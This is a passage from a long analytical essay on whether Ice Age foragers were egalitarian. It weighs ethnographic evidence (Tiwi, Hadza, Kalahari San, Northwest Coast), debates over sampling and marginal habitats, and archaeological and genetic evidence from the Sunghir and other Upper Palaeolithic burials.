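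The model shows that equal influence could produce these camps, but other causes might too. A couple might live with the wife's mother while their children are small because she helps care for them, even if the husband makes the final decision. Still, equal influence over residence would matter because moving is one of the main ways foragers escape domination. A woman who can bring her husband to her brothers' camp has some protection against him, even if he talks more at meetings.

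### The elders of Aboriginal Australia

Older men had much more formal authority in many parts of Aboriginal Australia. They controlled initiation and the secret knowledge that went with it, and they had a large say in who younger people married. C. W. M. Hart and Arnold Pilling described an extreme case in *The Tiwi of North Australia* (1960). The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off the northern coast, promised girls in marriage at or before birth and expected every woman to have a husband. Successful old men had many wives, while a man usually waited until his late thirties for his first young wife.

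Late marriage for men makes widespread polygyny possible even if as many boys are born as girls. Suppose women marry at 14 and men at 35, everyone past those ages is married, and 2 per cent of people die each year. In a population of constant size, there would be about 1.5 wives for every married man. About a third of the boys alive at 14 would die before they reached 35.

Age differs from other kinds of rank because people move through it. A young Tiwi man could expect to become an elder if he lived long enough, so inequality over whole lifetimes was smaller than inequality at any given time. But men who died young never benefited from this, and older women had no equivalent of the older men's right to a dozen young wives.

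The power of Aboriginal elders is a problem for the argument that mobility keeps foragers equal. Foragers in much of Australia lived at low densities, stored little and moved often, so young men should have been able to leave anyone who dominated them. But moving to another camp did little to help a young man get a wife or a place in the ritual, because the old men there controlled these too.

Woodburn avoided the difficulty by classing Aboriginal Australians as delayed-return, on the grounds that men held rights over the marriages of their female kin. This keeps his theory consistent, but it means a society can move camp and store little food and still be unequal. An archaeologist inferring the politics of an Ice Age band from its campsites would also need to know its marriage rules, which leave hardly any trace.

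### What Hadza did in private

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's account of how foragers remain fairly equal depends on self-interest. Much of the experimental evidence comes from the Hadza study by Kristopher Smith and colleagues. According to the journal's press release, *Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers* (2026), the researchers asked 117 adults to divide food between themselves and an unnamed campmate. Participants started with either more or less than the other person and could give food or take it. The researchers interviewed them privately, away from camp, and told them their choices would be anonymous.

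When participants started with more than a campmate, 40.9 per cent gave some away and 30 per cent took even more. When they started with less, 58.8 per cent took from the campmate. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* adds that participants rarely chose an equal split when they could keep more, and that many took everything.

This is good evidence against the idea that Hadza share mainly because they want everyone to have the same. It doesn't show that they are selfish in daily life, because they made their choices in the experiment in private. A man who brings an antelope into camp faces people who can see the meat, ask for some and remember whether he refused. In earlier experiments described in Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved*, Hadza contributed honey-filled straws to a common pot. How much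 they gave depended on the norms of their current camp rather than on a fixed personal generosity.

Anthropologists call the usual way of getting a share demand-sharing, a term Nicolas Peterson made familiar in 1993 with his work on Aboriginal Australians. People ask for what they want, or simply start eating, rather than wait for a gift. Refusing is embarrassing, and an owner who refuses may not get help later, so he gives. He also has less reason to accumulate things, because other people would get most of any surplus.

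Self-interest can therefore make a camp more equal if people who have less are willing to ask. In an interview for Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous* (2026), one of the researchers behind the experiment said it was ironic that inequality increases when people who have less are unwilling to take. But altruism may also play a part, since about two in five participants gave food away when nobody could hold it against them if they didn't. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* likewise attributes equal outcomes to social pressure and demand-sharing as well as altruism.

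### A definition that allows inequality

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose defining egalitarian societies as those in which social and ecological circumstances let most people secure their own resources, status and autonomy. They list six processes that help maintain this situation: demand-sharing, risk-pooling, levelling, building a reputation for generosity, deciding by consensus and moving away.

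The definition fits the Hadza better than a test of equal outcomes does. An unskilled Hadza hunter can still get meat, ignore a boaster and move to another camp, even if the best hunter has a younger wife. In PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, Stibbard-Hawkes says that the reaction against the "noble savage" has gone too far and has led some researchers, including Graeber and Wengrow, to dismiss the idea of egalitarian societies entirely.

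But "most" is a weak requirement. In a Northwest Coast village where 15 per cent of the people were slaves, the other 85 per cent were still a large majority. Such a village could still count as egalitarian if commoners really secured their own food when a chief owned the fishing site. Because the definition leaves this in doubt, it needs a stricter condition, such as that nobody may be owned.

The new definition demands more equality between the sexes than Woodburn's or Boehm's. Men are only about half of the adults, so their freedom alone isn't enough to qualify a society in which women are not free. An older description in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* counts a society as relatively egalitarian when differences in power are small *within* categories of age and gender, and people mostly earn their status rather than inherit it. The Tiwi might pass at least part of that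 test, but they would probably fail the new one because young men and women had so little control over marriage.

The three goods in the definition can also conflict. Levelling protects most people's status by keeping the most successful from enjoying theirs. A talented hunter who has to belittle every kill may have more freedom than a king's subject but less than he would like. Buitron, Mühlfried and Steinmüller emphasise this tension between levelling and autonomy in *Nightmare egalitarianism* (2026), and connect the effort to make people equal with envy, mistrust and violence.

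### Who can walk away

The management scholars Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) also challenge the definition in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary that the journal has accepted. They agree that the processes behind equality matter more than equal outcomes, but object that people differ in their ability to use these processes. They draw on intersectionality, the idea that sex, age, kinship and other differences combine to put people in distinct positions instead of adding up one by one. For example, an old woman with six sons in camp has different options from a young mother without kin nearby.

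Meliou and Ramoglou apply this mainly to the freedom to move away. A person may be free to leave in principle but unable to because they have small children, are physically weak or have no relatives to join. Similarly, open discussion favours people who are already influential, and someone without friends will find it harder to demand a share of meat.

Their commentary contains no new measurements from foragers, but the point is sound, and the earlier argument about patrons shows how much it could matter. The salmon chief could take almost 50 baskets from a family that would lose 10 by moving. If a widow with small children would lose 30, he could take almost 70 from her. The same reasoning applies to an overbearing husband or brother in a mobile band. Researchers therefore can't learn much from average mobility about the people most at risk of domination, and they should record who leaves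 after a quarrel. As of early October 2026, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden do not seem to have published a reply.

### Whether the new definition rescues the older claim

The new definition replaces the idea that foragers are equal in wealth, power and status. Among anthropologists, Woodburn comes closest to that idea in his account of the Hadza and !Kung, but the measured differences show that even immediate-return peoples are not fully equal in these ways. The new definition also drops the popular explanation that foragers share because they have an unusual love of fairness.

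Boehm's claim still holds in a modified form. A group in which nobody can give orders can still have better hunters, popular fathers and talkative men, and levelling is one of the six processes. But the claim becomes narrower once women and young people are counted, because the freedom of adult men can rest partly on control over everyone else. Supporters of the older view often mention this exception briefly before speaking of "equals". For a majority of the people in some of these societies, that control may have mattered more than the equality among adult men.

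The new wording also defines egalitarian societies as those whose circumstances let people look after themselves, which makes the importance of circumstances true by definition. To find out what causes autonomy, researchers would have to measure it separately, for example by recording whose refusals others accept, and then test whether open land, shared meat or a hatred of bossiness best predicts it. They could do this among living foragers. For the Pleistocene, they can sometimes reconstruct the land and the food, but they have to infer whether a woman could refuse a husband or a young man could ignore an elder.

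## Whether recent foragers can stand in for Pleistocene ones

The case for ancient equality depends on an analogy between recent foragers and Pleistocene ones. Critics doubt that recent foragers are a good sample. Farmers may have taken the best land, neighbours and governments may have changed the foragers' politics before any anthropologist arrived, and researchers may leave out the societies that don't fit.

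### The marginal habitat hypothesis

According to the marginal habitat hypothesis, farmers pushed the surviving foragers onto land nobody else wanted. If that is right, the ethnographic record mostly shows how foragers live in deserts, cold country and dense forest, and is a poor guide to how earlier foragers lived on good land.

To test this, researchers have mostly measured how good land is by its net primary productivity, the amount of new plant growth each year after subtracting what the plants use to stay alive. Scientists estimate it from satellite data in grams of carbon per square metre. Because plants feed both people and the animals they hunt, it gives a rough idea of how much food a place can provide.

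Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe made the first such test in *How Marginal Are Forager Habitats?* (2007). They used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 societies chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. The 36 forager societies lived on land with an average productivity of 600 grams, compared with 737 grams for the 150 farming and herding societies. The difference was not statistically significant, and it came mainly from foragers in the far north, where farming was impossible. Porter and Marlowe add, in a passage quoted by the archaeology blog A Very Remote Period Indeed (2006), that foragers in warm climates had slightly better land than farmers, though this difference was not significant either.

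A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups had equally good land. Calculated from the spread of values within each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −25 to 300 grams. The foragers' land could therefore have been anywhere from slightly better than the farmers' to about 40 per cent less productive.

In *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?* (2019), Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues repeated the test on the same societies, using fifteen years of satellite measurements instead of five. They drew circles of 15 and 120 kilometres around each society and looked at the best land in each circle as well as the average. They found no significant difference in land quality between foragers, gardeners and intensive farmers, while herders had the poorest land.

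Their results also suggest why so many people believe the hypothesis. The best land near the !Kung produced about 416 grams, roughly a third of what the statistical model predicted for foragers at that distance from the equator, so the most famous foragers in the world are extreme outliers. The Hadza had land about twice as productive by the same measure and are just as well known for having no rulers, so poor desert land can't be the only reason for the equality anthropologists saw.

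Marlowe (2005) makes another point against the hypothesis in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*. Many of the foragers on the least productive land lived in central Australia, and farmers can't have pushed them there because Australia had no farmers before about 1800.

Unlike the two earlier tests, a third found that foragers did live on less productive land. In *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?* (2023), Medupe, Roberts and colleagues used a much larger collection of 1,188 societies and counted as foragers all those that got less than 16 per cent of their living from agriculture. The earlier tests had used a limit of 10 per cent and also excluded people who kept many animals. The new rule has no separate limit on livestock, as Medupe and colleagues describe it, so it may have counted some herders as foragers. Herders have the poorest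 land of all, so including them could by itself produce the result. When the same researchers used a sample that separated herders from foragers, the foragers' land was about as productive as that of intensive farmers. The two earlier tests therefore look more trustworthy on this point.

### What plant growth leaves out

All three tests may have measured the wrong thing. The first two compared foragers only with farmers who had not industrialised. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves major river valleys, such as those of the Nile, Ganges, Yangtze and Mississippi, badly under-represented. Foragers are also missing from South Africa's Cape coast, which may have been a refuge for early *Homo sapiens* when the climate was harsh. Singh and Glowacki expect that adding industrial societies would make the foragers' land look worse. That seems likely, although nobody had shown it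 when they wrote.

Plant growth is also a poor measure of food. A rainforest produces a great deal of plant matter, but much of it is wood, and much of the rest is poisonous, scattered or high in the canopy. The Mbuti of the Congo and the Sirionó of Bolivia are therefore classed as living on excellent land, though they may have had trouble finding enough to eat. Marlowe replies that rainforest contains so much more plant matter than savanna that it usually contains more food in total, even if a smaller fraction is edible. But a family lives on what it can reach in a day, so the total matters less than he suggests.

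Famine is a more direct measure of whether people had enough to eat. *Hunter-gatherers have less famine than agriculturalists* (Berbesque, Marlowe and colleagues, 2014) reports the finding in its title, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that foragers lived on hopeless land. The finding is weaker evidence about the land itself, because foragers may have avoided famine by moving when food ran short.

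Wet places may also be less attractive to foragers than they look. For *Forager Habitat Quality*, Cunningham (2020) followed women as they gathered food in neighbouring wet and dry parts of the Okavango Delta in Botswana. The women generally got more energy from the dry areas, although he had expected the wet ones to be better. This is a reason not to assume that farmers always took the best foraging land. He studied only women's foraging, so his results don't show how much food a whole community could have got from the delta, including its fish.

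Fish are the most serious omission, because productivity on land doesn't count food from water. Only seven of the 36 forager societies had more than about one person per square mile, and six of those seven relied on fishing. Marlowe found that richer plant growth let foragers live at higher population densities but didn't make their camps larger. Camps averaged about 30 people almost everywhere. He attributes the large ranked villages of the Northwest Coast to salmon runs that made weirs and smokehouses worth building, and thinks the general richness of the environment matters much less.

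If Marlowe is right, average productivity hardly matters to the argument about chiefs. Suppose one forager territory in twenty had a rich fishing site, and farmers took only those territories. The average productivity of the remaining nineteen would hardly change, but the record would lose most of its chiefs. The habitat objection is therefore weak for foragers who lived mainly from the land but still strong for those who lived beside rich waters. *Coastal hunter-gatherers and social evolution* similarly attributes the belief that coastal foragers were late or anomalous partly to biases in the ethnographic and archaeological records.

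Cunningham and colleagues doubt that many people lived at high densities in tropical Africa during the Pleistocene. The sea is less productive near the equator, and recent African foragers have not reached high densities even where the wildlife was intact. This argument is weaker for the Cape, which lies well south of the tropics.

### The Kalahari debate

Dealings with farmers and traders may have changed even foragers on decent land. Anthropologists have argued about this most fiercely over the San foragers of the Kalahari, who include the !Kung. In *Land Filled with Flies* (1989), Edwin Wilmsen attacked the idea that the San had been isolated until recently. He had already suggested in 1983 that they might be "classless today precisely because they are the underclass in an intrusive class structure". If so, the equality Lee saw in the 1960s was a result of poverty and is poor evidence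 of how people lived in the Ice Age.

Solway and Lee (1990), in *Foragers, Genuine or Spurious?*, divide the critics' case into four claims: that farmers and herders reached the Kalahari much earlier than scholars had thought, that foragers then joined regional trading networks, that they lost their independence long before Europeans wrote about them, and that their sharing and equality come from poverty or from resistance to stronger neighbours. Solway and Lee accept only the first as well established. Excavators had found Iron Age settlements dating from as early as AD 500 in parts of the Kalahari, and Iron Age goods at some forager sites. Such goods are evidence of exchange, but they don't show that one group controlled the other.

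Solway and Lee compare two groups of San. One group, in western Kweneng in the southern Kalahari, had lived alongside the Bantu-speaking Kgalagadi for at least two hundred years. After 1840 the Kwena, a Tswana chiefdom, took skins, ivory and ostrich feathers from the Kgalagadi as tribute, to trade for guns. The Kgalagadi got many of the skins from San hunters, who used other people's dogs and sometimes their guns, handed over the hides, and kept part of the meat.

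A colonial officer travelling there in 1887 called the San "slaves pure and simple", but he also reported that they had no fixed home and often lived miles from water, moving as the supply of wild melons and roots changed. Solway and Lee point out that real slaves would have been working for their masters instead of moving around to find melons. Melons gave the San both food and water, so they could do without their neighbours for much of the year, which limited what anyone could demand from them.

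The !Kung around Dobe, further north, had only occasional contact with outsiders until fairly recently. Solway and Lee conclude that foragers can be "autonomous without being isolated", and that each group's history has to be studied separately. This seems right, so evidence of servitude in one part of the Kalahari can't simply be extended to the rest.

The two sides never agreed. Lee and the anthropologist Mathias Guenther accused Wilmsen's book of "a density of error and misrepresentation unrivaled in recent anthropology". Wilmsen (2003) quotes the charge in his reply, *Further Lessons in Kalahari Ethnography and History*. Much of the quarrel was about who traded what in the nineteenth century, which matters less here than how contact could have made people equal.

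Wilmsen's explanation is weak on this point. Being poor and subordinate to outsiders may keep a man from getting rich, but it doesn't stop him from bossing his own relatives. Peasants and serfs in many parts of the world have had powerful headmen of their own. Poverty also doesn't explain why !Kung hunters belittled one another's kills.

The archaeologist Carmel Schrire, quoted by Solway and Lee, asked the more difficult question of whether foragers around the world resemble one another because they all found similar ways of coping with more powerful neighbours. If so, it would undermine the usual argument that a practice found among unrelated peoples must be old. Thomson and colleagues chose four African forager groups that were unlikely to share recent ancestry. In the three that relied most on immediate returns, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who acted like a superior. That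 similarity is hard to explain by shared ancestry, but it might come from the groups' shared experience of farmers and herders.

Australia is a partial test because its foragers had no farming neighbours for most of their history. If such neighbours made foragers equal, Aboriginal Australians should have been less equal than the !Kung. In some ways they were, since their elders had considerable power over young men and women, and this gives Schrire's suggestion some support. But the elders were not a ruling class, and mobile people there generally had nothing like the hereditary nobles of the Northwest Coast.

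### Leaders, camps and clans before contact

The strongest evidence that contact changed !Kung politics comes from older reports about their leaders. Singh and Glowacki cite two, by Louis Fourie in 1928 and Lorna Marshall in 1965. Both suggest that !Kung leadership was hereditary and restricted to men, with inheritance rules that varied by area. Both also report that people regarded the leader as the true owner of the waterhole, and Marshall adds that visitors were supposed to ask him before drinking.

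The two reports differ on how much power a leader had. Marshall, describing the Nyae Nyae area in the 1950s, thought that leaders could not coerce anyone and mostly expressed what the group had already agreed. Fourie wrote that a leader had "considerable influence in the life of the community". Polly Wiessner, who has studied the Ju/'hoansi for decades, writes that leadership declined between the two periods. Bantu-speaking herders moved into !Kung country in the 1920s, Tswana headmen took control of land with government support, and !Kung families became clients of Tswana and Herero cattle owners. By the time Lee arrived in 1963, !Kung leaders had therefore been losing importance for about forty years.

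This should make us less confident that the !Kung had always lived as Lee described them. But an inherited position with influence is still compatible with Boehm's kind of egalitarianism, so the crucial question is whether a leader could refuse people water. In a desert, a man who can keep others from the only waterhole can demand almost anything from them, but owning it gives him little power if he has to say yes to everyone who asks politely. Marshall's leaders seem closer to this second kind of owner, and Fourie's brief remark about influence doesn't establish that earlier leaders were different.

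Contact also changed how people moved and how many lived together. Fisher-foragers in New Guinea split into smaller groups after colonial governments ended local warfare. In Borneo, trade may have produced a mobile way of life that only looks ancient. Outsiders long thought of the Penan as extremely primitive hunters, but in 1984 Carl Hoffman argued that they lived as they did because it was a good way to collect rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for Chinese traders. Other specialists on Borneo disputed his account, so this explanation is possible but not proven. Trade was clearly important to the Mbuti, who got an estimated 60 per cent of their calories through exchange with farmers.

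Clans and other lasting kin groups could disappear too. Wiessner reports that the Ju/'hoansi once had named groups that held land rights and whose members had to marry outside the group. The Eastern Pomo of California and the Copper Inuit of Arctic Canada may have lost similar groups. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, however, records all three peoples as having none. These losses are evidence against the picture of small, loosely connected bands. They are weaker evidence about rank, because clan members can own land together without anyone giving orders.

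### Which way contact distorts the record

Most of these changes would make foragers look more equal than they used to be. A government that settles disputes removes one reason to have a local leader, and peace removes the need for war leaders. Epidemics and migration can also destroy the groups that someone might have led.

But contact can also create leaders. Colonial officials wanted someone to collect taxes and answer for the others, and often appointed a chief where none had existed. Traders preferred to deal with one man, who could grow powerful by controlling guns and metal. The fur trade may have increased slavery on the Northwest Coast, and mounted hunting on the Plains brought people together in the large camps controlled by the police Lowie described. Even in western Kweneng, the Kgalagadi elite did most of the dealing with the Kwena, so trade gave a few families an advantage.

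Whether contact made a group more or less equal seems to depend on what the group had to offer. Foragers who lived near much stronger neighbours and controlled little that those neighbours wanted would tend to lose their leaders. Those who controlled valuable goods or a trade route had a chance to become richer and more hierarchical. If this is broadly true, contact widened the difference between the two kinds of forager. Recent bands would then be too equal to represent Pleistocene foragers and recent chiefdoms too unequal, so no single correction could be right for both.

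The earliest reports are therefore especially valuable, even when they are short. Archaeology can also show which institutions are older than contact. For example, inherited rank appeared around the Salish Sea long before Europeans arrived, so the fur trade can't have created it. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether a !Kung leader in 1700 could give orders. Supporters of the nomadic-egalitarian model most need to establish that mobile foragers were equal, so the uncertainty about contact weakens their case more than their critics'.

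### How Boehm and Marlowe chose their foragers

For *Moral Origins*, Boehm narrowed the ethnographic record to about 150 societies he considered "Late Pleistocene appropriate". He left out mounted hunters, people drawn into the fur trade, groups that depended on farmers, and settled foragers who stored food. The last exclusion is the controversial one. It removed most of the societies with chiefs and slaves, so a sceptic could say that Boehm found egalitarian ancestors because of how he chose his sample.

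Boehm's argument would be circular if he had excluded societies for being hierarchical, but his defenders can reply that he excluded them for being settled. That rule would also drop the half of Singh and Glowacki's settled cases that have no mark for inequality. It would keep mobile societies even if old men dominated everyone else in them, so the sample could have contradicted his argument.

Marlowe used a rule that has even less to do with politics. He began with 478 forager societies and excluded only mounted hunters and people in cold climates, because nobody hunted on horseback in the Pleistocene and he thought modern humans had lived in very cold places only for the last 30,000 years. Of the 401 societies for which he had information on diet, 179 remained. The exclusions lowered the typical camp size slightly, from about 30 people to 26, and raised the typical number of moves from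 five a year to seven. The remaining societies still included some that never moved and at least one whose local groups averaged 250 people.

Marlowe's rule excluded most of the ranked fishing societies from his sample because they lived in cold places. The rule didn't mention rank or settlement, which is probably the best answer to the charge of circularity. He also argued that researchers should leave complex foragers out when modelling earlier periods, though he thought such foragers might have been fairly common near the end of the Pleistocene. He was cautious about using any recent foragers mainly because older peoples had less efficient tools, so they could get less food from the same place.

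Excluding settled people is reasonable for learning how mobile people lived, but it can't show what proportion of Pleistocene people were mobile, because the rule assumes an answer to that question. Boehm therefore needs separate evidence that settled life was rare before he can move from "mobile foragers are egalitarian" to "nearly all our ancestors were egalitarian".

The climate rule makes sense for Africa 100,000 years ago, but someone studying the reindeer hunters of Ice Age France needs the cold-climate foragers that Marlowe removed. A sample for the whole Late Pleistocene would have to change with time and place.

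Marlowe points out that the record has no foragers around the Mediterranean or in most of Eurasia, because early states replaced or absorbed them before ethnographers could describe them. About 72 per cent of the 401 societies came from the Americas, where probably nobody lived for most of the Late Pleistocene. His exclusions reduced that share to 45 per cent.

Dense populations also seem to be missing. The highest density for any Old World society in Marlowe's table is 123 people per 100 square kilometres. The New Guinean foragers in Singh and Glowacki's hypothetical example lived at 2,500, about twenty times that density. Marlowe must either have left these people out or measured their population over a much larger area. Even a very large collection of societies can leave out the ones that matter most to the argument about hierarchy.

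### What a matched analogy can support

A better method is to match past people to recent ones by the conditions they lived in, instead of choosing the !Kung or the Tlingit to represent everyone. A researcher first finds a condition that goes with a particular kind of politics among recent foragers, such as scattered food with weak leaders. The researcher then explains the connection and checks whether it holds among unrelated peoples. It makes sense to look for the same condition in the past only after these steps. Animal bones, plant remains and climate records can provide evidence of it.

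The argument that people stay equal when they can easily leave works well as an analogy between recent and Pleistocene foragers. It holds even when contact has changed some details, since the San of western Kweneng escaped full control by their neighbours for much the same reason.

With this method, an overall estimate requires knowing how many people lived under each condition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of recent foragers with scattered food have no coercive rulers, but only 40 per cent of those beside rich, defensible food do. If 90 per cent of Pleistocene people depended on scattered food, 85 per cent of all people would have lived without such rulers. If only 60 per cent did, the figure would be 70 per cent. Most people would have had no coercive rulers in either case, but whether nearly all had none depends on how many relied on scattered food.

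Foragers in similar environments can also live quite differently. Singh and Glowacki cite reports that Mbuti who hunted with bows lived in camps of about 36 people, while those who hunted with nets in the same region's rainforest lived in camps averaging 150. The !Kung camps that Lee counted in 1964 had between 9 and 117 residents. Matching a past group to a recent one by climate and food can therefore suggest a range of possible group sizes and politics, but it can't identify the right one with much confidence.

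Some Pleistocene conditions have no modern equivalent. No recent forager hunted mammoths on the cold grasslands that once stretched across northern Eurasia. People living 120,000 years ago may also have had only spears and clubs, whereas Hadza and !Kung men can kill from a distance with poisoned arrows, which makes an ambitious man easier to stop. People without such weapons could still have killed a bully in his sleep or attacked him together, but this would have been riskier, so the balance of power within a camp may have been somewhat different from anything an anthropologist has seen.

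## What Pleistocene archaeology shows about rank

No recent foragers closely match Ice Age people, so even scant direct evidence from the period is valuable. Most of the direct evidence about rank comes from European graves. Singh and Glowacki think that some Late Pleistocene societies were stratified, but they acknowledge that most of the sites with signs of settled life or inequality are in Europe or around the Mediterranean and are less than about 35,000 years old. *Homo sapiens* had by then existed for more than 250,000 years, so even a firm conclusion about these sites would cover only the last part of human history before farming.

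### Four rich burials

About 34,000 years ago, people camped at Sunghir, on the edge of what is now the Russian city of Vladimir, and dug two graves there. *Diversity and differential disposal of the dead at Sunghir* (Trinkaus and Buzhilova, 2018) describes both. One held a man of 35 to 45 who had died at once from a cut at the base of his neck. He had about 3,000 mammoth ivory beads on his body, 25 ivory arm bands, and twelve fox teeth across his forehead.

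The other grave held two boys, aged about 12 and 10, lying head to head. The older boy had roughly 5,000 beads and a belt of more than 250 fox teeth, and the younger had roughly 5,400 beads. Sixteen mammoth-ivory spears, the longest 2.47 metres, lay beside them, along with animal carvings and openwork disks. The grave also contained an adult's thigh bone with its ends removed and its hollow filled with ochre, a red pigment.

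The man and the two boys had about 13,400 ivory beads between them, and a damaged burial above the boys held more. The next largest collections from burials of the same stage have 600 to 700 beads, made of shell and teeth. *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* gives an estimate of some 10,000 hours of work for the Sunghir beads, or about 45 minutes per bead. If every bead took equally long, the boys' share took about 7,800 hours. Ten adults each working an hour a day could have finished it in a little over two years. That is a remarkable amount of work to bury with two children, but a single band could have done it without anyone giving orders.

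At Dolní Věstonice, in the Czech Republic, people buried three adolescents or young adults side by side on ochre-stained soil. The outer two wore elaborate headdresses. The site belongs to the Pavlovian culture, which *Chronological and genetic analysis of an Upper Palaeolithic female infant burial* dates to between about 31,000 and 29,000 years ago.

The boy known as the Prince of Arene Candide, after the cave on the Italian coast where he was found, died between 28,000 and 27,400 years ago, aged 14 to 17. According to Live Science's *Stone Age teenager was mauled by a bear 28,000 years ago*, he lay on ochre in a headdress of hundreds of pierced shells and deer teeth, with ivory pendants and a blade of imported flint.

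The woman from Saint-Germain-la-Rivière, in south-western France, lived much later. Bradshaw Foundation puts her death at around 19,000 calendar years ago. Books often give her age as about 16,000 years, which is an uncalibrated radiocarbon figure. She wore 70 red deer teeth. Vanhaeren and d'Errico (2005), in *Grave goods from the Saint-Germain-la-Rivière burial*, point out that red deer are almost absent from animal remains of that date in the region, so the teeth probably came from far away. They were canines, and a stag has only two suitable for ornaments, so 70 teeth required at least 35 animals, and probably many more, because the collection contains few matching pairs. Vanhaeren and d'Errico take the rarity of the teeth and their careful selection as evidence of social inequality.

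### Inherited rank

The children at Sunghir are the best evidence for inherited rank. A great hunter can earn a rich burial, but a boy of ten has had little time to do so. The people who buried him must have honoured him for something else, and his family is an obvious candidate. In Archaeology's *Alternative Deathstyles*, Erik Trinkaus takes the luxury goods to confirm that people at Sunghir were born into specific roles. In their paper, he and Buzhilova claim only that differences in status may explain the rich burials of children.

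Infants of the period at Borsuka in Poland, Krems-Wachtberg in Austria and Mal'ta in Siberia also received ochre, beads or jewellery. If parents commonly dressed their children in beads, the Sunghir boys differ from other children mainly in how many they had. Bead clusters in the settlement's soil, apparently from discarded clothing, suggest that people other than those in the graves also wore beaded clothes. The boys' beads were about two-thirds the size of the man's, so people probably made them for children instead of taking them from an adult's old coat.

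The boys' teeth also fit poorly with a privileged childhood. Both boys had several bands of defective enamel, which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. Northwest Coast nobles ate much better than everyone else in bad years, so the sons of a ruling family would probably show some sign of that protection. Illness could have caused the bands even if the boys ate well, and both had abnormal skeletons. Still, nothing in their bones suggests that the boys got better food as well as beads.

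### Unusual bodies and unusual deaths

Wengrow and Graeber think these people received rich burials because they were strange. The younger Sunghir boy had short and strongly bowed thigh bones. The older boy had slight muscle attachments, an oddly projecting upper jaw and almost no wear on his teeth. One of the three people in the Dolní Věstonice grave was also deformed. Other elaborate graves held a person with dwarfism, at Romito in southern Italy, and an exceptionally tall one, at Grimaldi on the Ligurian coast. Wengrow and Graeber argue that a ruling class would be unlikely to contain so many people with unusual bodies by chance.

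Wengrow and Graeber add that burying a body intact and clothed was itself abnormal. The living seem to have stripped or broken up most corpses, and sometimes made the teeth into jewellery. In several graves, people weighed the body down with stones or covered it with mammoth shoulder blades. Wengrow and Graeber suggest that mourners both revered and feared these dead, and they call hereditary ranking "the most improbable interpretation of all".

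That goes too far, because Trinkaus and Buzhilova find marked abnormalities in only a third of the well-preserved burials of this stage. They also ask whether the figure reflects the choice of whom to bury or the hardships of Ice Age life. Answering that would require knowing how common such abnormalities were among people who did not receive burials, and most of their skeletons have disappeared. A third would be a striking excess if one living person in ten had a marked abnormality, but hardly an excess if three in ten did. Wengrow and Graeber suggest that the normal skeletons may have belonged to people who stood out in ways that left no trace in bone, which could be true but makes their theory very hard to refute.

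Rank and physical difference could both explain the same burial, since a disabled child could also be a chief's son. A powerful family would have been well placed to give such a child an unusual funeral.

A dramatic death might also have prompted special treatment. A bear injured the Prince, who seems to have lived long enough for companions to care for him. The man at Sunghir died from a neck wound, but Trinkaus and Buzhilova reason that his ornaments probably reflect how he dressed in life, because he died so suddenly and the beads seem to have been part of his clothes. If so, how he died can't explain them.

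### Honour without power

The graves may also reflect esteem or grief rather than authority. A Hadza man can be a famous hunter without being able to give his neighbours orders, and a grieving camp might give such a man, or his son, an elaborate funeral.

The people of Sunghir buried sixteen ivory spears and two years' worth of beadwork with their dead, which kept these goods from any heir. Ivory spears took great effort to make, and broken ones from the settlement suggest that people hunted with them. Woodburn's immediate-return foragers stop valuables from piling up by gambling and sharing, and burying them with the dead would have a similar effect. However, Northwest Coast nobles destroyed heirlooms to display their rank, so destroying wealth is compatible with both egalitarian and ranked societies.

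Trinkaus and Buzhilova count 21 males and 13 females among burials of this stage, which is not a significant imbalance, and find no consistent difference between the sexes in how elaborate the burials were. This is mild evidence against rule by a few senior men, because such a society might have reserved its most elaborate burials for them.

The children's graves make it likely that some people at Sunghir received honours they had not earned. This counts against the view that all Ice Age foragers were equal in wealth and status, as Woodburn's definition requires. It counts much less against Boehm's view, because beads are poor evidence of whether some people had to obey others. The boys would have been buried with many of the same objects whether their parents were chiefs, respected elders without authority, or members of a camp that felt responsible for two sick children.

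There are also very few burials. Trinkaus and Buzhilova work with 38 graves from this stage, most of them from the Gravettian culture, which lasted from about 34,000 to 24,000 years ago. That is roughly one known grave for every 260 years. The sample is too small to show whether Sunghir was an ordinary community whose graves happened to survive or the most unequal one in Europe.

### What ancient DNA can say about Sunghir

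If the rich graves at Sunghir belonged to one ruling family, the people in them should be related. Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues (2017), in *Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers*, tested this by sequencing DNA from the man, the two boys and the adult thigh bone. All four individuals were male, including the younger boy, whom earlier researchers had taken for a girl. No two of them were related to the third degree or closer, which rules out brothers, a father and son, an uncle and nephew, and first cousins.

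The boys were therefore not brothers, the man was not their father, and the thigh bone was not a grandfather's. The boys and the owner of the bone did have identical mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, and belonged to the same male line. They probably shared more distant ancestors, as one would expect in a small population.

These results count against the simplest account of inherited rank but leave others open. The boys could have come from two leading families, or one could have been of high birth and the other his companion. Four people are also too few to reveal a dynasty. Evidence of one would be several generations of relatives with rich burials, and unrelated people nearby with plain ones.

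Sikora and colleagues also used DNA to estimate the size of the population in which the Sunghir group found mates. Someone whose parents are close relatives inherits long stretches of identical DNA from both, and the Sunghir genomes had few of these. The pattern fits an effective population of about 200 to 500, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity. The real population was probably larger. They infer that small groups avoided inbreeding by exchanging partners within a wider network, as many recent foragers do. They caution that their evidence comes from one site and that only the two boys were certainly buried at the same time.

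This is good evidence for one part of the nomadic-egalitarian model, that small bands belong to a larger community. It is much weaker evidence for equality. Genomes can't show whether the man in the first grave gave orders, and Northwest Coast households had chiefs and slaves even though they also included distant relatives and unrelated people.

### Mammoth-bone houses and Göbekli Tepe

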